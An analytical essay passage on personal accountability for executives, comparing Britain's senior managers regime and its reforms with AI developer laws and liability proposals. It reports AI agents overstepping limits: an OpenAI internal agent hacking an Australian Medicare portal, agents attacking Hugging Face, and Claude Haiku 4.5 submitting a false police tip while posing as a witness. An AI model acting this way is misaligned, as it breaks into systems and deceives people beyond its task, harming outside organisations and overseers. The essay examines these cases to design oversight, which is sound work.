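Studies of how investors reacted to certification found different results. In the summer of 2002, American regulators ordered the heads of several hundred large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem, in *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?* (2007), found little difference in share-price reaction between companies that certified and those that did not. Beverly Hirtle's *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company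 CEOs* (2006) covered only banks and found that their shares rose when they certified. The two results are compatible if outsiders find banks harder to understand than other companies, and so learn more from a bank's sworn statement.

Certifying accounts is a much narrower duty than the one SM&CR imposes. Executives can truthfully certify accounts that accurately describe a reckless loan book. The British duty extends to how they ran the business, including the reckless lending itself, but whether they took "reasonable steps" is far more open to dispute than whether a number in the accounts is true.

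### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Britain is now cutting the regime back. The review began in December 2022, and in July 2025 the government and the regulators set out to halve the burden on firms while keeping individual accountability. The first changes, in April 2026, were modest. For example, according to the FCA, a firm now has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a successor when a senior manager leaves unexpectedly. It previously had to obtain approval in that time.

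The second phase goes much further. It combines changes to the law with regulators' proposals of 22 October 2026, which EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) summarises.

| Part of the regime | Present rule | Planned change |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of senior managers | A regulator approves each appointment first | For some roles, the firm vets the candidate and notifies the regulator |
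| Statements of responsibilities | The law sets detailed requirements | Regulators set the requirements in their rulebooks |
| Certification | Firms certify staff every year | Formal certificates end, but firms must still check that staff are suitable |
| Conduct rules | Firms must report disciplinary action over breaches | For most staff, firms report only final warnings and dismissals |
| Duty of responsibility | Senior managers must take reasonable steps | No change |

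The case for ending certificates is fairly strong. Firms told the Treasury that certification required thousands of individual assessments each year, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. Most responding organisations were financial firms or their trade bodies, but nobody produced clear evidence that the certificates prevented misconduct.

Letting firms vet more of their own senior managers is a larger concession. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' warnings about it, and some respondents told the Treasury that a firm might appoint an unsuitable person under pressure from its parent company. The Treasury replies that regulators could still insist on approving appointments at particular firms, and could intervene after an appointment if concerns arose. But removing somebody already in the job is harder than refusing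 to approve them beforehand.

The FCA acknowledges that regulators could have less information and fewer tools for prevention. It estimates that firms would save £229.9 million a year, about 53 per cent of what they now spend on the regime, and that the net benefit over ten years would be £1.91 billion after £61.7 million of transition costs. Ten years of those savings, discounted at the Treasury's usual rate of 3.5 per cent, are worth about £1.98 billion. Subtracting the transition costs leaves almost exactly the FCA's figure, so the estimate appears to include no cost for any extra misconduct.

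These plans also weaken the argument that the regime works by prevention. They keep the duty of responsibility, which regulators enforce after something has gone wrong, and cut back the checks that come before. If supervisors know less about who is running a bank, the regime will depend more on penalties, which have so far been rare and slow.

The plans are not final. The UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) had reached the House of Commons by 27 November. The regulators are taking comments until 22 January 2027 and hope to introduce the new rules in the second half of that year.

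### Banks that use AI

While regulators were simplifying SM&CR, the FCA asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to examine how AI might change retail financial services by 2030. One of the review's opening questions was whether SM&CR was still fit for purpose, according to JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services* (2026).

Mills reported in July 2026 that the overall framework, including the senior managers regime, "remains sound". Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) quotes this finding and adds that there will be no separate AI rulebook. But Mills expects the framework to come under strain as AI moves from assisting staff to acting with more autonomy, according to CMS's *The Mills Review* (2026). One of the review's seven recommendations, listed in the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services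 (The Mills Review)* (2026), is to monitor that transition and adapt the rules.

The regime makes it easy to identify who is responsible. If a bank lets an AI agent negotiate with customers who have fallen behind on their loans, the executive in charge of lending still answers for that business. The reasonable steps she should take are much harder to define. She could train human staff, listen to a sample of their calls and discipline anyone who bullied a customer. But an AI agent may handle thousands of conversations at once, and a supplier may alter the underlying model without the bank noticing the change until customers complain.

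Based on the Abarca case, the executive would probably need to test the agent before using it, keep reassessing the supplier, and look for evidence beyond the supplier's own assurances. She should also limit what the agent can agree to without a person's approval. If regulators demanded too little, managers could blame the model as conveniently as they once blamed committees, but no sensible manager would accept the job if she were required to understand every output.

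Some risks are beyond any one manager's control. Many banks may rely on the same few AI models, so a single fault could affect all of them at once. *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) reports the review's conclusion that supervisors can't keep handling such risks firm by firm. An executive can arrange a backup supplier for her own bank, but she can't know whether every other bank has chosen the same one.

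The FCA has since published examples of good practice in using AI. In November the lawyer David Rundle complained that they do little to clarify what the regulator expects (Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*).

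## Named responsibility inside AI developers

If a British bank's AI agent mistreats borrowers, regulators know which executive to question. No AI law yet identifies such an executive at the company that built the model. The new laws place nearly all their duties and penalties on companies. Lawmakers in California and New York each drafted a duty for senior staff, but neither took effect.

### What the law asks of individuals

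California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to describe their internal governance in their frameworks, but not to name anybody. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to the California State Assembly. The law's penalties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum for one violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest of them.

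The law does protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for warning the authorities or their managers about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If a warning contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter, though a report isn't shared with anyone accused in it. This makes it harder for directors who receive the reports to claim later that they didn't know about a problem.

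A risk counts as a catastrophic danger only if it threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Wharton reports criticism that such a high bar for protection could discourage employees from speaking up.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act went further, requiring developers to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance", according to the New York State Senate text. Cooley reports that the amendments of March 2026 removed that duty and the act's whistleblower protections. When the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a developer will have to give the state three contacts, whose only stated duty is to receive inquiries. The company will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

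An early draft of California's SB 1047 would also have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a yearly certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury, according to the legislative database LegiPlex. Legislators removed the perjury clause before passing the bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. An Illinois bill, *SB3444*, would ban materially false statements in a developer's certification.

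The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) mentions no requirement in the congressional bill for an executive to sign a certificate. Wilfully defying an emergency order to suspend a model would be a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, but the summary mentions no personal penalty for an executive who ignored warnings before such an order.

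The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest to the British approach. Developers that sign it must divide four jobs among their board, executives and staff: overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking independently that it is adequate. The code suggests that the executive in charge of monitoring should not also run the research or products that create the risk. Signatories describe this division in the frameworks they give the Commission's AI Office. But the AI Act lets the Commission fine only the company, so an executive who neglects one of these jobs faces no personal penalty under the Act.

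### A responsibilities map for a developer

A responsibilities map like those of British banks might look like this for an AI developer:

| Area | Senior manager | What the manager would answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Head of evaluations | Whether testers tried hard enough to draw out dangerous abilities, and whether they described the results accurately |
| Release | Chief executive | The decision to release a model, including any decision to overrule the head of evaluations |
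| Security of the weights | Chief information security officer | Who can copy the weights, and how soon the company would notice a theft |
| Internal use | Head of research | What agents can reach during training, testing and research, and who monitors them |
| Incident reporting | Chief risk officer | Searching for incidents, and telling victims and authorities about them promptly |

The chief executive is responsible for the release decision because she is under commercial pressure to launch and can overrule everyone else. If the responsibility map gave that decision to the head of evaluations, the chief executive could force a release and the head of evaluations would take the blame. A separate manager is responsible for incident reporting, because otherwise the head of research would decide whether to report her own failures.

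When an evaluation uses the live internet, two managers could easily each assume that the other has contained the agent. The head of evaluations designs the test, but the head of research controls the systems it runs on. This map makes the head of research responsible for containment in every run, whatever its purpose. That assignment matters because two of the best-documented incidents of 2026 happened inside developers, before or apart from any release.

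### The Medicare breach

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and texts tabled in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

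OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for public cybersecurity tips. The agency's staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also raised the matter with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

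Under the map, the head of research would answer for the breach itself, though the case against her is arguable. Nobody could expect her to read billions of runs, but she could have used software to block or flag an agent's attempts to break into outside systems. She would argue that research on health spending looked harmless and that developers had seen few such break-ins by June. A regulator should judge her by what she could have known then, before the attack on Hugging Face in July.

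The chief risk officer would have more difficulty defending her conduct. OpenAI took up to 54 days to document the breach, which the size of the review might excuse. The next 29 days are harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew which agency its agent had hacked. A reasonable manager would have called the agency's security chief and followed up until somebody confirmed receipt. She might reply that her team needed time to verify the finding, but the team could have warned the agency while verifying it.

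Under British-style rules, Altman would be liable only if a regulator showed that he had neglected a duty of his own, for example by failing to put someone competent in charge of incident reporting.

### The false police tip

In the other, smaller incident, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders on 18 July. Anthropic had asked the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model posed as someone with knowledge of a case, as *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably misled nobody. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder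 website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

The head of research would again answer for the act, and would have a weaker defence than in the Medicare case. The agent in June had to find a way into a protected system, whereas Haiku only had to fill in a form, which is an obvious thing for a model to do when its task is to use random webpages. A manager could have prevented this by using saved copies of the pages or blocking submissions. The penalty should still be small, since so little harm followed.

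Before deciding whether the chief risk officer acted too slowly, a regulator would need to know when in those 81 days Anthropic's staff found the tip. The fault lies in the monitoring if they found it in early October, and in the reporting if they found it in July.

### Whether either incident was reportable

Current state laws probably did not require a report of either incident. California requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must report a model's deception only if the model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception shows a greatly increased risk of catastrophe. New York's definitions are the same. The text of the FRONTIER Act on Rep. Trahan's website would make any loss of control reportable, even without an injury. That would probably cover the Medicare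 breach, though Anthropic could argue that Haiku was doing roughly what its task invited.

Reporting deadlines would have helped with only part of the delay. California gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report an incident, and New York gives 72 hours. If those rules had covered the Medicare breach and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, the reports would have been due in California on 27 August and in New York on 15 August. But neither deadline pushes a company to discover an incident sooner. The reports would also have gone to state officials, not to Services Australia.

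### The argument for personal accountability

The case for extending a senior-manager regime to AI developers rests on four premises:

1. Regulators can trace harmful decisions to particular people.
2. Those people can know in advance which steps are reasonable.
3. A regulator can fine them or remove them from their jobs.
4. The prospect of this changes how they behave.

In many AI incidents, nobody decided to take the harmful action. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) cites an investigation which found that around 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board in July and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. No manager ordered the attack, but somebody approved running those agents with reduced safeguards, and somebody judged that the barriers around them were strong enough. A regulator could trace these decisions if the developer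 kept a record of who approved each kind of run.

But the person named on the record may have had little power. A company could make its head of safety responsible for internal agents while the head of research controlled the budget and the computers. American food and drug law has dealt with a similar problem. Slabe cites two Supreme Court cases, *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975), in which the court upheld the convictions of senior officers for violations they had not committed themselves and may not have known about. Officers had a defence if they could show that they were powerless to prevent the violation.

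That defence would protect a head of safety who was overruled, but nobody would be accountable unless the law also covered whoever overruled her. The map should therefore assign each duty to a person who can stop the activity. It should also record each time the head of safety asks for staff, money or a delay and is refused, and who refused.

Reasonable care is harder to define for AI developers than for banks. Carlos Abarca, the TSB executive fined in 2023, worked in an industry with long experience of moving customers' records between computer systems. AI developers have no settled standard of care for systems of agents, which hardly existed two years ago. The FRONTIER Act's general benchmark is that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk. A licensed verifier may be able to judge whether a model meets that benchmark, but a head of research can't use it to decide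 how closely to monitor an agent day to day.

Senators have discussed a more useful version, a proposed "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps (*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026, carrying a Reuters report). The officials who assessed that proof could gradually build a collection of examples of good and bad practice, as bank supervisors do.

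In the meantime, personal duties could start with matters that competent people already largely agree on. For example, an agent without safeguards should not have open internet access unless a named person has approved it, and someone should promptly tell an organisation that it has been hacked. A judgement that a model falls just short of a biological threshold is a poor basis for a personal fine, because honest experts may disagree about it. A manager could still be held accountable for hiding or misreporting the evidence behind that judgement.

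No regulator can currently ban an AI executive for a safety failure as British regulators can ban a banker. Congress or a state could create that power, but founders would be hard to discipline. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had removed him then lost their seats. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so its board cannot discipline him against his will.

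A regulator could penalise a founder without the board's permission, but it would need an effective sanction. A fine based on salary would be trivial for many founders. If a founder had a salary of $100,000 and shares worth $5 billion, a fine of 10 per cent of pay would be $10,000, or 0.0002 per cent of the value of the shares. A ban would be more effective, unless the founder could use his votes to install a loyal successor and keep giving instructions. British regulators address this problem in banking by also vetting anyone who wants to acquire 10 per cent or more of a bank.

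New York will collect some of the information such a rule would need. Under the RAISE Act, a privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it, according to the New York State Senate. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50 per cent or more. Zuckerberg owns well under a fifth of Meta's shares, so he might not appear on the list even though he controls the company.

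Evidence from banking suggests that personal risk can make managers more careful, but Britain's penalties have been too rare and slow to show how much. There is no evidence yet for AI. Personal liability might also deter able people from taking the posts. Few people know how to contain advanced agents, and they could take well-paid research jobs that carry no such liability. Requiring only reasonable steps should reassure many of them, since that standard doesn't punish bad luck. The risk of losing good candidates is greatest if the law covers safety posts but not the executives who control product launches.

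Personal liability could also discourage managers from looking for problems. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its own evaluation runs and disclosed three intrusions that nobody had noticed, as Slabe describes. A manager who expected a fine for each intrusion might have ordered a less thorough review.

Suppose a review has a 50 per cent chance of finding an incident, which the manager would then have to report, while outsiders have a 5 per cent chance of discovering it. With the same penalty *P* in both cases, her expected penalty is 0.5*P* if she reviews and 0.05*P* if she does not. If the regulator cut the penalty to a quarter for prompt reporting and tripled it for failing to review, her expected penalties would be 0.125*P* and 0.15*P*, and she would be slightly better off reviewing. A personal regime for AI would need a similar arrangement, because developers hold most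 of the records.

### Strict liability for the company

The law could also put the whole burden on the company through strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its activity causes even if it took every precaution. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would apply this rule to frontier developers. It covers incidents that cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or that significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. Victims could sue individually or as a group, and a developer could not defend itself by arguing that the AI model had acted on its own.

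Strict liability for the developer would cover harm that no manager could reasonably have prevented, which a regime based on reasonable steps leaves unpunished. It would also compensate victims, while a fine on an executive normally goes to the state. Victims would not have to prove what went wrong inside a company whose records they can't see. The developer would be liable even if the responsible manager had left. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from copies and modified versions for five years after release.

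But the model bill would not have applied to the Medicare breach or the police tip, because neither came near its thresholds. A proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, which Slabe discusses, would cover such incidents by treating frontier development like keeping wild animals and making developers pay for any damage. Services Australia could then have claimed the cost of its investigation. Victims would still have to be willing to sue, and Hugging Face, which depends on good relations with the rest of the industry, formed a partnership with OpenAI instead of suing.

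Strict liability also deters less when the possible harm exceeds what the company owns. If a developer worth $50 billion creates a 1 per cent chance of $500 billion in damage, the expected harm is $5 billion. The company can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $0.5 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 billion on a precaution that removed the danger, even though the precaution would prevent five times that much expected harm. A manager whose career was at stake might argue for the precaution anyway.

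### Corporate crime

Criminal law could punish the company without waiting for a victim to sue. But a prosecutor usually needs a person with a guilty mind, and an AI agent is not a person. The scholar Mihailis Diamantis would solve this by attributing an AI system's conduct to the firm that controls and benefits from it, much as American law attributes an employee's conduct to an employer. Slabe objects that the quality of the company's safeguards would then not affect its guilt.

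One proposal is a new offence modelled on the British crime of failing to prevent fraud. A prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set level and that the company had developed and deployed it. Internal use would count as deployment. The company would be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Britain once planned to reverse the burden of proof in this way for senior bankers. The objection to reversing it is weaker here because no individual could go to prison under the offence and the company has the evidence.

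The offence would work best where fault is spread across an organisation. If research, security and evaluation staff each made a small, forgivable mistake, a regulator might have no case against any of their managers, but a court could still find that the company's precautions as a whole were inadequate. The court could then put the company on probation or order it to build a compliance programme or withdraw a model, none of which a fine on one executive would achieve.

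Slabe concedes that offences like this rarely produce convictions. Shareholders would also bear most of a corporate fine, so it might not affect an executive with little stake in the company. But at trial, a court would examine a developer's safeguards in public and rule on whether they were reasonable. A few such rulings would give managers much of the standard of care they now lack, and make it fairer to hold them personally responsible for meeting it.
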